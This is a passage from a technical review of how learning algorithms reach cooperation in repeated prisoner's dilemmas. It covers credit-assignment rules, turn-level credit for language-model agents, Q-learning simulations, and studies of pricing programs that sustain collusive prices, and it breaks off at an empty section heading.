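A second theorem shows that learners that explore reach either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating strategy of step 2, both cooperative, with probability as close to 1 as desired if the exploration and learning rates are low enough. In simulations at γ = 0.6, low exploration and learning rates usually led to cooperation, while 20 per cent exploration prevented it. Bertrand and colleagues also trained neural networks, first against a random partner and then in self-play, and the networks moved from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift.

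Chance variation in what learners observe can also lead them out of mutual defection. In simulations by Geng and colleagues with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, Q-learners began with estimates that favoured defection in every situation but, on average across 100 runs, moved to win-stay, lose-shift. Grim trigger would not have been stable at this γ with the final exploration rate of 1 per cent. The learners updated their estimates from batches of 64 rounds, and batch averages fluctuate. A large enough fluctuation can make cooperation look better than defection for long enough to change both players' behaviour.

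The evidence for this explanation is partly indirect. Geng and colleagues calculated how batch size affects escape from defection in the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round, and found that smaller batches made escape much faster. For the repeated donation game, the evidence comes from the simulation itself. Exploration in that simulation began at 100 per cent, so the learners at first played at random regardless of their estimates.

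### Cooperation caused by too little exploration

Optimistic estimates also help explain the cooperation without reciprocity that Geng and colleagues found in a one-shot donation game. In that game, each of the two Q-learners has only one estimate for cooperating and one for defecting.

Suppose that both learners currently favour cooperation. They defect only when they explore, so the estimate for defection changes slowly. Those few trials earn a high reward because the partner is cooperating, and the estimate for defection gradually rises above the estimate for cooperation. Both learners then switch to defection. Now they defect in nearly every round, usually against each other, so the estimate for defection drops quickly. The estimate for cooperation hardly changes, because they rarely try it. Both switch back when cooperation soon looks better again.

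The learners hover around the point where the two estimates are equal, but they spend more time on the cooperative side because they drift slowly towards defection and return quickly. Under Geng and colleagues' formula with b = 2 and c = 1, cooperation is the favoured move 99.5 per cent of the time at 1 per cent exploration, and 83 per cent of the time at 20 per cent. Above about 29 per cent exploration, this behaviour disappears.

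The exploration limit, 1 − √(c/b), doesn't depend on γ, so the same behaviour can arise with per-round reward. Bertrand and colleagues describe a similar equilibrium from earlier work on learners without memory and regard it as an artefact of that setting.

The analysis depends on the special case in which both learners start with the same sufficiently optimistic estimates and update after every round. Because they switch actions together, each learner mostly defects when the other does, which makes defection look bad. A researcher who finds cooperation under per-round reward can test this explanation by increasing exploration or lowering the starting estimates.

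### The starting mix in a population

In a population, some members may be reciprocal enough from the start that others get higher payoffs by cooperating. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners, each playing a repeated donation game with every member of the population. The learners used reactive strategies, with p and q between 0.001 and 0.999. After each set of games, every learner changed its p and q slightly in the direction that would most increase its average payoff. Wolfe and Plotkin call these learners myopic because they make only small, local changes, but each learner's payoff covers the whole repeated game.

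The starting strategies were random and b was twice c, so only about one in eight had a p − q above c/b, which was one half. At first, therefore, every learner gained by lowering both p and q. All of them soon reached the lowest possible q, so they almost never cooperated after a defection. They still differed in p, and what happened next depended on how p was distributed.

Wolfe and Plotkin prove two sufficient conditions for this stage. Let s stand for a member's p − q. To test for tit-for-tat, calculate

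(bs − c)(1 + s)

for every member and take the average. The term is positive for members with s above c/b and negative for the others. If the average is positive and q stays at its minimum, the whole population moves to tit-for-tat. Even the learner with the least reciprocity then gains by raising p, and so does everyone else. Each increase in p makes the average larger, so the process continues.

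The test for always defecting multiplies each positive term by about 1/(1 − s)² before taking the average. If the average is still negative, the population ends up always defecting. The extra weight accounts for the most reciprocal learners, which gain the most from meeting others like themselves because one act of cooperation between them can start a long run of cooperation.

With b = 1 and c = 0.5, a tit-for-tat player contributes about 1 to the first average and a player that always defects contributes −0.5. In a population of only these two types, tit-for-tat wins if its share is above one third. If the reciprocators have s = 0.6 instead, their share must be above about 76 per cent. If their share is below about 33 per cent, everyone ends up defecting, by the second test. Between these two shares, the theorem doesn't determine the outcome.

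The result for tit-for-tat is idealised, because q doesn't stay at its minimum. Once every learner's s exceeds c/b, all of them gain by becoming more forgiving. In the simulations, cooperative populations ended near generous tit-for-tat, which almost always returns cooperation and forgives some defections, about half of them with these payoffs.

Starting from random strategies, the population ended up always defecting when all learners changed at the same rate, but reached generous tit-for-tat when their learning rates varied widely. More reciprocity survived the first stage when the rates varied, because slow learners still had a high p when most of the others had already become defectors. Against a defector, p hardly affects a player's payoff, because there is rarely any cooperation to return. The slow learners therefore lowered q while barely lowering p.

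Wolfe and Plotkin checked this explanation by changing the learning rates once q had reached its minimum. A population that had varied rates until then still reached generous tit-for-tat when they switched every member to the same low rate. A population that had equal rates until then still ended up defecting when they switched its members to varied rates. Varied learning rates can preserve existing reciprocity but can't create it. The distribution of p when q reached its minimum mattered more than the learning rates afterward.

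Geng and colleagues found a similar sequence with agents that chose among 100 fixed reactive strategies according to their long-run payoffs. The agents began by choosing uniformly at random, then moved first towards always defecting and later to tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat. They then cycled among generous tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and a strategy that does the opposite of tit-for-tat, while the cooperation rate remained close to 100 per cent. The available strategies included one very close to tit-for-tat from the beginning, so the agents only had to select reciprocity rather than build it up from their own moves.

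These population results may not carry over to a single pair. When Wolfe and Plotkin added small random changes to each learning step, even a population with equal learning rates reached a strategy close to generous tit-for-tat. A single pair of learners with the same kind of noise still ended in mutual defection.

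## How algorithms credit a move with its later effects

A learning algorithm works from a record of moves and payoffs, and it needs a rule for crediting payoffs to moves. Policy-gradient methods weight each move by payoffs the program actually received. Q-learning instead uses its value estimate for each situation to update its estimate for the situation before.

### Three credit rules for a policy-gradient learner

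A policy-gradient learner stores its policy in a set of adjustable numbers, written θ, and changes them after each game or batch of games. For every move a(t) that it made in a situation s(t), it calculates ∇ log π(a(t) | s(t)), the direction in which θ would have to change to make that move more likely in that situation. It multiplies each direction by a weight W(t) and adds up the results:

change in θ = α · Σ W(t) · ∇ log π(a(t) | s(t))

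where α is a small learning rate. If two moves are equally likely, the one with the larger weight becomes more frequent. The credit rule determines which payoffs go into W(t). Per-round credit uses only the payoff of round t. Reward-to-go, the standard name for cumulative reward in this role, uses the payoffs from round t onward. Whole-game credit gives every move the total for the game.

Take a three-round game against tit-for-tat with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and no discounting. A program that plays C, C, C earns 3, 3 and 3. One that plays C, D, C earns 3, 5 and 0, because tit-for-tat copies the defection in round three. The second move then has these weights:

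| Credit rule | Weight of the second move | If it was C | If it was D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-round | r(2) | 3 | 5 |
| Reward-to-go | r(2) + r(3) | 6 | 5 |
| Whole-game | r(1) + r(2) + r(3) | 9 | 8 |

Per-round credit favours defection, while reward-to-go and whole-game credit favour cooperation. With discounting, the reward-to-go is 3 + 3γ for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so cooperation is favoured only when γ is above 2/3, which is also the threshold for steady cooperation with tit-for-tat.

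### Why whole-game credit has the same average effect

Suppose the program always cooperates in rounds one and three, and cooperates in round two with probability one half. A single number x controls this probability, and raising x makes cooperation more likely. With the usual logistic formula, the direction is +½ for cooperation and −½ for defection, so each game moves x by half the weight, leaving out the learning rate.

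| Credit rule | Change in x after C | Change in x after D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-round | +1.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Reward-to-go | +3 | −2.5 | +0.25 |
| Whole-game | +4.5 | −4 | +0.25 |

Reward-to-go and whole-game credit produce the same average change, but individual changes vary more with whole-game credit. The two methods' weights differ only by the 3 points from round one, which the program earned before it chose its second move. Those points add 1.5 to the change after cooperation and subtract 1.5 after defection, so their effects cancel on average.

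The cancellation holds for any probability, not just one half, because the probabilities of all moves sum to 1, so making one move more likely makes the others less likely by the same total amount. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial on policy optimisation, derives the general result. Earlier payoffs add noise to the updates without changing their average, so a learner that includes them needs more games to reach the same accuracy.

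A survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), multiplies out the update to show which terms disappear. In a ten-round game, pairing each move with each payoff gives 100 terms. Ten pair a move with the payoff of its own round, 45 with a later payoff, and 45 with an earlier one. Whole-game credit keeps all 100. Reward-to-go drops the 45 terms with an earlier payoff, which average zero. Per-round credit also drops the 45 with a later payoff, so it leaves out every effect of the partner's retaliation.

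Discounting makes the two averages differ. If the whole-game total discounts every payoff back to round one, its average update for a move in round t is γ^(t−1) times the average reward-to-go update. This doesn't change which move the update favours, but it gives late rounds less influence. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) includes this factor in the reward-to-go update, while the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves it out.

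If the trainer gives only a single total at the end of the game, the learner has to credit each move with the whole game's reward. This makes learning harder but leaves the goal the same. Crediting each move with only its own round's reward changes the goal, so training on more games would only teach the program to defect more reliably.

The timing of payoffs can change the goal if the trainer discounts the lump sum itself. In the three-round example, the total arrives one round after the second move, so cooperation is worth 9γ and defection 8γ. Cooperation is therefore better at any γ above 0, whereas defection is better for γ below 2/3 when payoffs arrive round by round. To keep the goal the same, the trainer has to discount each payoff before adding them up.

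### How Q-learning passes value back

Instead of adding up the payoffs that followed a move, a Q-learner shifts its estimate for that move towards

r + γ · (highest estimate in the next situation).

Suppose a Q-learner with γ = 0.9 plays against tit-for-tat, starting with all four of its estimates at 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume it replaces all four at once in each pass.

| Pass | Partner about to cooperate: C | Partner about to cooperate: D | Partner about to defect: C | Partner about to defect: D |
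|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 9.75 | 9.05 | 6.75 | 5.05 |
| Limit | 30 | 29.3 | 27 | 25.3 |

After the first pass, the estimates equal the payoffs of a single round, and defection looks better in both situations. In the second pass, cooperation leads to a situation worth 5 and defection to one worth 1, and cooperation now looks better. Each update uses estimates from only one round ahead, but repeated updates carry later payoffs back to earlier moves. With γ = 0, the estimates would not change after the first pass.

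Real learners change only the estimate for the move they made, and only by a fraction of the difference, between 1 and 10 per cent in the simulations of *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022). Because each update adds the discounted estimate for the next round, a move that earns little in its own round can still acquire a high value. The players that Bertrand and colleagues analysed alternated for a time between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. During that time, defecting after mutual cooperation gained value in this way from the cooperation that followed.

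Lump-sum rewards are especially awkward for this method. If the total arrives after round ten, the first game changes only the estimate for the last move. Each further game can carry the value back by one round, so the estimate for the opening move doesn't change until the tenth game. Another problem remains however many games are played, because the total depends on all ten rounds but the estimate for the last move averages over every earlier history that led to the same situation. Unless the learner can also see its points so far, this averaging hides much of an early move's effect on the total.

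### Memory as a condition for credit

Q-learning credits a move with later effects through the value of the situation the move leads to, so it can do this only if the learner can tell the resulting situations apart. Researchers commonly define the situation as both players' last moves, as *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) does.

Now suppose the program gets no information about the previous round. It then has only one situation and two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Either move leads back to the same situation, so the update adds the same future value to both estimates. That value cancels when the program compares the moves, leaving only the current round's payoffs, as if γ were 0. Raising γ therefore doesn't help the program learn that tit-for-tat returns its cooperation. If it cooperates anyway, there must be another cause, such as too little exploration.

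A policy-gradient learner without memory can still credit cooperation correctly, because it uses the payoffs that actually followed each move. Suppose it cooperates with probability p in every round against tit-for-tat. In a typical round, cooperating lowers its immediate payoff by 1 + p points on average, but raises its next payoff by 4 − p points on average, because the partner then cooperates. The gain is larger than the loss for every p. Apart from a small opposing effect in the last round, undiscounted reward-to-go therefore pushes p towards 1, and the learner comes to cooperate unconditionally.

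A Q-learner that observes its own last move but not its partner's has enough information against tit-for-tat, because its own last move determines what the partner does next. It doesn't have enough against grim trigger, because after it cooperates, the partner may be about to cooperate or may have switched permanently to defection, and the program has a single estimate for both cases. Neither algorithm can train such a program to reciprocate unless the program can infer the partner's move from something else, such as its own last payoff.

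### Noise, horizon and baselines

Longer games make it harder to isolate the effect of one move. Suppose a program cooperates with probability one half in each round against tit-for-tat. Cooperating instead of defecting in one round in the middle of the game raises its expected total by 2 points, whether the game lasts 10 rounds or 100. But variation in its other moves gives the total a standard deviation of about 3 points over 10 rounds and 10 points over 100. An algorithm that credits each move with the whole game's total therefore needs more than ten times as many of the longer games to measure one move's effect equally well, though each longer game also contains ten times as many moves to learn from.

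The learner can reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline from the weight, a number that doesn't depend on the move it chose. In the three-round example, the average reward-to-go in round two is 5.5. Subtracting it gives cooperation a weight of +0.5 and defection −0.5, so x rises by 0.25 whichever move the learner made. The baseline removes all the noise here. In a longer game, some would remain because later moves also vary, but the benefit is still large. In the 100-round game above, the average total is about 227 points. Without a baseline, every move gets a weight of roughly that size, which hides a difference of 2 points.

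Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, for the same reason that earlier payoffs cancel. The baseline may vary with the situation, and a common choice is the expected reward-to-go from that situation. In a repeated dilemma, for example, 3 points may be a good result after mutual defection but an ordinary one after mutual cooperation. But the learner then has to estimate these expectations, usually with a second neural network called a critic. Some methods for language models skip this step and use the average score of a group of games as the baseline.

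In generalized advantage estimation, the critic's estimates can also replace later payoffs. A setting λ, from 0 to 1, controls how much of the score comes from actual payoffs. At λ = 1, the learner uses all of them and subtracts the critic's estimate. At λ = 0, it uses only the current payoff and the critic's estimate for the next situation, much as Q-learning does. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) compares the two extremes: at λ = 1, the update is correct on average even with a poor critic but keeps the noise of the full sum, while at λ = 0 it is much less noisy but biased by the critic's errors. For example, a critic that hasn't yet learned that defection brings retaliation would leave the resulting losses out of the score.

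Lowering the discount factor, γ, also reduces noise, because distant payoffs then contribute less. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) explains that heavy discounting makes updates steadier, but they no longer point towards the highest undiscounted total. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) uses γ to reduce noise even though the goal is to maximise the undiscounted total.

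If payoffs vary independently between rounds, an endless game has as much noise as about 50 undiscounted rounds at γ = 0.99, about 5 at γ = 0.9, and 1.6 at γ = 0.6. But at γ = 0.6, cooperating in the three-round example scores 4.8, while defecting still scores 5. Lowering γ only to stabilise training can therefore remove the reason to cooperate, a risk that using a baseline avoids.

### Turn-level credit for language-model agents

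Each turn a language-model agent takes may be a message to a person or a call to a tool such as a search engine. According to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), many training methods score the entire exchange by its final result, and credit assignment becomes harder as exchanges grow longer. *RTPO* (2026) explains that such a score is a poor guide to any one turn because it mixes the turn's own effect with the quality of the situation before it and chance events afterwards. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes several remedies, including language models that judge each turn and methods that derive a score for each turn from the final outcome.

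In this literature, "turn-level credit" usually means crediting a move with the reward from that turn onward (reward-to-go), with some payoffs arriving before the episode ends, rather than with that round's reward alone. Comparing it with whole-episode credit therefore mainly tests the effect of noise in the learning signal, as long as both count the same payoffs.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, made this comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model that searched Wikipedia in one turn and answered a trivia question in the next. One version of the training added the rewards for searching and answering into a single score for the whole exchange. Another credited each reward to its own turn and also gave the search turn credit for the answer. The model gave exactly the right answer to 33.5 per cent of validation questions with the single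 score and to 50.1 per cent with turn-level credit.

The search engine was not a responsive partner. Besides assigning credit differently, the turn-level version compared alternative moves from the same situation and rescaled the search and answer rewards separately, which can change their relative importance. In a second experiment, with a critic and up to four turns, average accuracy over seven sets of questions was 44.7 per cent with turn-level credit and 42.9 per cent with a single score. The lower figure came from an earlier paper, so this small gap may partly reflect other differences in training.

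Wei and colleagues also split exchanges into separate turns and trained models on each turn as a complete task with its own reward, which is close to per-round reward. Accuracy was only 29.3 per cent. These models often earned high rewards for intermediate steps but low rewards for final answers, as one would expect if the training had changed the goal.

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared two ways to credit a move when the partner can respond to it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in self-play on three games, crediting each move with either the reward-to-go from that turn or the total reward for the whole game. The table gives normalised returns on the game each model trained on, with separate figures for moving first and second where the roles differ.

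| Game | Reward-to-go | Whole-game credit |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 75.3 / 32.1 | 74.6 / 24.2 |
| Kuhn poker | 79.0 / 22.5 | 92.5 / 21.0 |
| Mini Hanabi | 55.6 | 53.2 |

Reward-to-go did better in most cases, but whole-game credit did clearly better for the first player in Kuhn poker. A player in that game makes at most two decisions, so finer credit has few decisions to distinguish, but this doesn't explain why whole-game credit did better. The partners responded to each other, but none of these games tests reciprocity under a conflict of interest, because tic-tac-toe and poker are purely competitive and Hanabi players share the same reward.

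The choice of baseline also matters with a responsive partner. In *SocialRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to pursue a private goal in conversation with another language model, whose goal was hidden. With the same rewards, models trained with a critic's estimate of each situation's value as the baseline achieved their goal 9.9 percentage points more often than models trained with a group average. Wang and colleagues argue that a group average fits long conversations poorly, because by the same turn one conversation may have reached a compromise while another is failing.

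*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) uses the user's next reaction to credit each of the agent's turns. It reports that adding this signal to the final result raised an average score from 34.7 to 39.4. When the experimenters shifted each reaction to a turn one step away, the score fell below the level reached with the final result alone. The signal therefore helped only when it was assigned to the turn that provoked the reaction, although the evidence comes from a single training run.

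Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, tested the scoring horizon more directly. They trained a document-editing assistant with a simulated user. Some versions of the training scored each response immediately, while others first simulated one to three further turns and scored the resulting conversation. Looking ahead produced better documents and more efficient conversations. In one coding example, an immediate measure of task success gave zero to both a wrong answer and a clarifying question, while looking ahead gave the question a much higher score. Like cooperating, asking a question sacrifices something now, in this case a turn, for a later benefit. But the simulated user had the same goal as the assistant, so the assistant had no incentive to exploit it and no need to reciprocate.

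An agent trained on one message at a time can still learn to account for later effects. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) uses complete dialogues to train a reward model that predicts how much each message will contribute, then trains the agent on single messages with those predictions as rewards. If the predictions are accurate, each message's reward already includes its later effects. Wang and colleagues nevertheless say this method neglects the cumulative value of a conversation. Their own method achieved more goals on average with the same base model (52.3 per cent against 48.6 per cent), but the two methods differed in their rewards as well as their horizons.

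## Simulations with small learning programs

In a simulation, a researcher can change the discount factor γ while keeping the game, the algorithm and the partner fixed. The researcher can also read the learned policy directly from the program, or force one player to defect and record how the other responds. Simulations that keep the algorithm fixed and vary γ provide the clearest evidence on scoring. Others keep cumulative reward and vary the partner, which helps explain why a long horizon so often fails to produce reciprocity.

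### Q-learners with different discount factors

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (*Algorithmic Cooperation*, 2024) trained pairs of Q-learners at discount factors of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95. The game had no random ending, so the discount factor changed only the weight on future rewards. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with R set to 32, 40 or 48, and the learners remembered one, two or three rounds. Kasberger and colleagues ran each combination 1,000 times, reducing exploration during training, and measured cooperation once both policies had stopped changing.

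Cooperation increased by about 9.5 percentage points on average for each 0.1 increase in γ. Averaged over the three memory lengths, it didn't exceed 60 per cent at any combination of γ and R. At γ = 0.5 and R = 32, the learners didn't cooperate at all.

The stability conditions for two learning players explain part of this pattern. With these payoffs, the formulas give the following thresholds for γ.

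| R | Grim trigger is stable above | Win-stay, lose-shift is stable above |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | Never |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Learners cooperated only where γ was above the threshold for grim trigger, but many pairs above it still defected. At γ = 0.75 and R = 40, both strategies are stable, yet there was almost no cooperation. At γ = 0.5 and R = 48, γ is more than five times either threshold, but cooperation was still below 3 per cent.

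A second calculation shows why a cooperative equilibrium may be hard to reach. Suppose a player with R = 40 and γ = 0.75 has to choose between grim trigger and always defecting, and its partner will use one of the same two strategies. The discounted totals are:

| Player's strategy | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 160 | 87 |
| Always defect | 125 | 100 |

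Grim trigger gains 35 points if the partner also plays it and loses 13 if the partner defects, so it is the better choice only if the partner plays grim trigger with a probability of at least 13/48, or 27 per cent. The required probability is 72 per cent at γ = 0.5 and 4.5 per cent at γ = 0.95. A longer horizon makes it worth risking cooperation with a partner that will probably defect. Kasberger and colleagues found more cooperation where the required probability was lower, but there is no sharp dividing line, as the lack of cooperation at 27 per cent shows.

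### Which strategies the learners adopted

Kasberger and colleagues identified the learned strategies by forcing one program to depart from its policy in three rounds and comparing the other program's moves with 25 known strategies. For learners with one round of memory, the researchers could also check the results against the Q-values, and the two methods nearly always agreed.

At low γ and R, most of these learners always defected. At γ of 0.9 or more and R of 40 or more, many adopted tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation or win-stay-lose-shift. Grim trigger's share was at most 0.1 per cent in any combination of γ and R.

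At R = 48 and γ of 0.9 or more, the most common strategy was what Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players have defected. Two programs that use it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, as Bertrand and colleagues' learners did for a time before reaching win-stay, lose-shift. Win-shift, lose-shift became so common at R = 48 that cooperation fell when γ rose from 0.9 to 0.95.

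A pair that plays win-shift, lose-shift cooperates in half of all rounds without reciprocating. After cooperating, each program defects regardless of what its partner did. After defecting, it defects again if its partner cooperated and cooperates if its partner defected, which is the reverse of reciprocity. These strategies aren't an equilibrium either, because a program could defect when its partner is about to cooperate, collect 50 points instead of 48, and return to the same cycle. So although a higher γ produced more cooperation in this experiment, only part of the increase came from reciprocal strategies.

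### How exploration and memory change the effect of γ

Kasberger and colleagues measured exploration as the number of times a learner would try each move in each situation through random moves alone. In the main experiment, this number was 20. With R = 40, γ = 0.9 and one round of memory, increasing it to 1,000 reduced cooperation from about 40 to about 20 per cent. At γ = 0.95, the same increase raised cooperation by about 29 percentage points, an estimate based on the change in the gap between the programs and people who played the same game. The apparent benefit of raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 depends heavily on how much the learners explore.

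With R = 32 and γ = 0.95, more exploration lowered cooperation by about 30 percentage points. Win-stay, lose-shift is never stable at that payoff, so some of the cooperation at low exploration probably came from learners that had stopped exploring too early. But this can't explain the drop at R = 40 and γ = 0.9, where the strategy is stable. In that same game, with exploration at 20, reducing the learning rate from 0.15 to 0.05 also cut cooperation from about 40 to about 16 per cent.

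Longer memory had a smaller and less consistent effect. In the main experiment, learners with three rounds of memory cooperated about 7 percentage points less than those with one, but across all the learning and exploration rates they cooperated very slightly more. A longer memory lets learners represent more elaborate punishments, but it also gives them more situations to learn about: 64 with three rounds of memory, compared with 4 with one.

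### Programs that set prices

Economists have run similar simulations with programs that set prices for competing firms. Charging a high price is a form of cooperation, because both firms earn more if both do it, but each can increase its profit in the current round by undercutting the other. Economists call this cooperation collusion because it harms the firms' customers.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) gave this task to Q-learners and ran 1,000 sessions under each set of conditions. In the standard version, two programs chose simultaneously from 15 prices, saw both prices from the previous round, and used γ = 0.95. They couldn't communicate and weren't instructed to collude. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, their prices settled somewhat below the monopoly price but well above the one-round equilibrium.

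When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other, the second program lowered its price too. Both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish defection for a limited time, which would be a form of reciprocity. They also found substantial collusion with three or four firms, though less than with two.

According to Kasberger and colleagues, Calvano and colleagues found that collusion increased with γ only when γ was already fairly high. A price well above the competitive level is therefore not a reliable sign that a program has learned to value the future.

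### High prices without foresight or memory

Myopic programs can also keep prices high. In an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, as Calvano and colleagues describe it, Q-learners chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Producing less raises the price, so it is the cooperative move. Myopic programs with no memory of past moves cut production even more than far-sighted programs with memory.

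This cannot be reciprocity, because the programs had no record of their rivals' moves. Calvano and colleagues suggest that the myopic programs had failed to find their best move.

Later research traced such failures to the learning process. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) review several examples in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. In one, by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, myopic programs that learned only from the price they had charged kept prices high. When the programs also calculated what every other price would have earned in the same round, prices fell to the competitive level. Both versions were myopic, so the difference came from the information used in each update. Hansen and colleagues obtained high prices from bandit algorithms, which keep one estimate for each price and cannot punish a rival.

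High prices can also persist because learning stops. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learners can get stuck at prices above the competitive level once they stop experimenting, and gives a lower bound on the probability that this happens. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) reviews models of firms that ignore their rivals. In one, each firm sets random prices for a while, estimates demand as if it were a monopolist, and then charges the price that looks best under that estimate. The error in the estimate can be enough to keep prices high.

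*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, cites work in which Q-learners didn't collude when they made enough random moves. It also finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices, so these simulations are better evidence about learning than about actual markets.

In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied to Asker, Fershtman and Pakes that the two groups' programs explored differently. They maintained that programs that explore at random do learn genuine collusion. They based this claim on how a trained program responds when its rival changes price.

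### Whether the pricing programs punish defection

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by training 1,024 pairs in Calvano and colleagues' environment and then switching learning off. They reproduced the original pattern. After one program was forced to undercut the other, the second program lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and both returned to their earlier prices or price cycle in 1,006.

They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the other program again lowered its price in response, and both returned as before. A program that reciprocates should not treat a more cooperative move the same way as a defection. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a punishment rule may respond to any departure from an agreed price, so this result alone doesn't establish whether the programs reciprocate.

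Their analysis of the frozen policies is harder to reconcile with punishment. In 914 pairs of policies, play returned to the same price or cycle from every possible combination of starting prices. High prices therefore returned after any disturbance, whatever its cause.

Punishment should also make undercutting unprofitable. Undercutting for one round lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, which agrees with Calvano and colleagues. But a program can deviate for longer. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best reply to each frozen policy and found that switching to it increased a program's profit by 17.5 per cent on average. The programs hadn't found these replies during training. When they faced a scripted grim-trigger partner, they undercut it and were punished permanently, although they could have kept the high price.

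The programs also failed to cooperate with programs they had not trained with. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured prices on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly), and the average fell from 0.67 for pairs that had trained together to 0.13 for pairs from separate training runs. In an earlier test by Calvano and colleagues, the programs kept learning after they were given new partners. Their profits fell from 85 per cent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to about 20 per cent, then partly recovered. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025), a review, cites similar failures when programs face new opponents and when exploration favours low prices.

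Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could write punishment rules by hand in the same 225-situation table, so lack of memory doesn't explain these results. However, their main simulations used a fixed training period with regular restarts, unlike the original, and only five pairs followed the original procedure more closely. Still, a drop in price after a defection is weak evidence of reciprocity unless the experimenter also tests responses to a cooperative change, a longer deviation and an unfamiliar partner.

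### Keeping cumulative reward and changing the partner

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, were early users of Q-learning in this game. They considered it well suited to an unknown opponent because it needs no model of its environment. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, summarises research showing that such learners come to cooperate with tit-for-tat but often end in mutual defection with each other, even though the scoring is the same.

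In Baker's own experiment, two neural networks played a donation game with b = 4 and c = 2. The game ended with probability 0.1 after each round, so the next round had a weight of 0.9. With these payoffs, cooperation is the best reply to tit-for-tat when that weight exceeds one half, as it did here. The networks observed both players' previous moves and had recurrent memory, which can carry information from earlier rounds. Both still learned to always defect when each received only its own payoffs.

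Baker then trained other networks with randomly chosen reward sharing, so that a network's reward included part of its partner's payoff in some games but not in others. The two networks saw different, unreliable estimates of how much reward they shared. A partner's moves could show whether it was rewarded for the network's payoff, which gave the network a reason to respond to them.

After training, Baker tested the networks for ten rounds in the original game, without sharing or uncertainty. They cooperated with copies of themselves. They also defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so they had learned to reciprocate instead of cooperating unconditionally. Baker averaged the results over ten training runs.

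Reciprocity depended on uncertainty about how rewards were shared, as well as on the sharing itself. It never emerged when partners shared rewards equally and knew that they did. It also depended on training against earlier versions of the networks. Baker suggests that learners need to meet partners that behave differently from one another, because two learners that both defect from early on have no reason to start responding to each other's choices.

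In another experiment, three networks took turns playing in pairs while the third watched. Baker kept one network out until the last round, then paired it with a scripted player it had only observed. The network usually cooperated if that player had always cooperated and defected if it had always defected. Responding to how a player has treated others is called indirect reciprocity.

The networks that learned reciprocity with γ = 0.9 also received rewards based on their partners' payoffs during training. Selfish networks with the same γ didn't learn it, so these experiments don't show that γ = 0.9 is enough for reciprocity.

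### Training against a large collection of fixed partners

A program can learn reciprocity from playing varied partners, even when its score counts only its own payoffs. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies against more than 170 opponents, none of which adapted to the strategies in training. For most types of strategy, they began with 40 candidates, kept the 10 with the highest payoffs, made altered copies of them, and repeated this for up to 500 generations. The method scores each strategy on complete matches, so it doesn't have to work out which move earned a later payoff.

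Harper and colleagues then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200 rounds in each match and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The eleven strategies with the highest median scores had all been trained. The top strategies never defected first, but they quickly retaliated against opponents that did. The best averaged 2.96 points a round, close to the 3 points that steady mutual cooperation earns.

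One trained strategy had only one round of memory. Its probabilities of cooperating were:

| Previous round | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 |
| Only the opponent defected | 0.52 |
| Only the strategy defected | 0 |
| Both defected | 0.12 |

After cooperating, this strategy reciprocates the opponent's last move, except that it forgives about half of defections. After defecting against a cooperator, it always defects again, so it exploits opponents that don't retaliate. When Harper and colleagues required fixed responses rather than probabilistic ones, training with one round of memory produced grim trigger, which the Q-learners of Kasberger and colleagues almost never adopted. Some of the training opponents in the Harper study retaliated from the start, while the Q-learners began by moving at random. The two studies also used different algorithms and payoffs.

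### How the success criterion changes the winner

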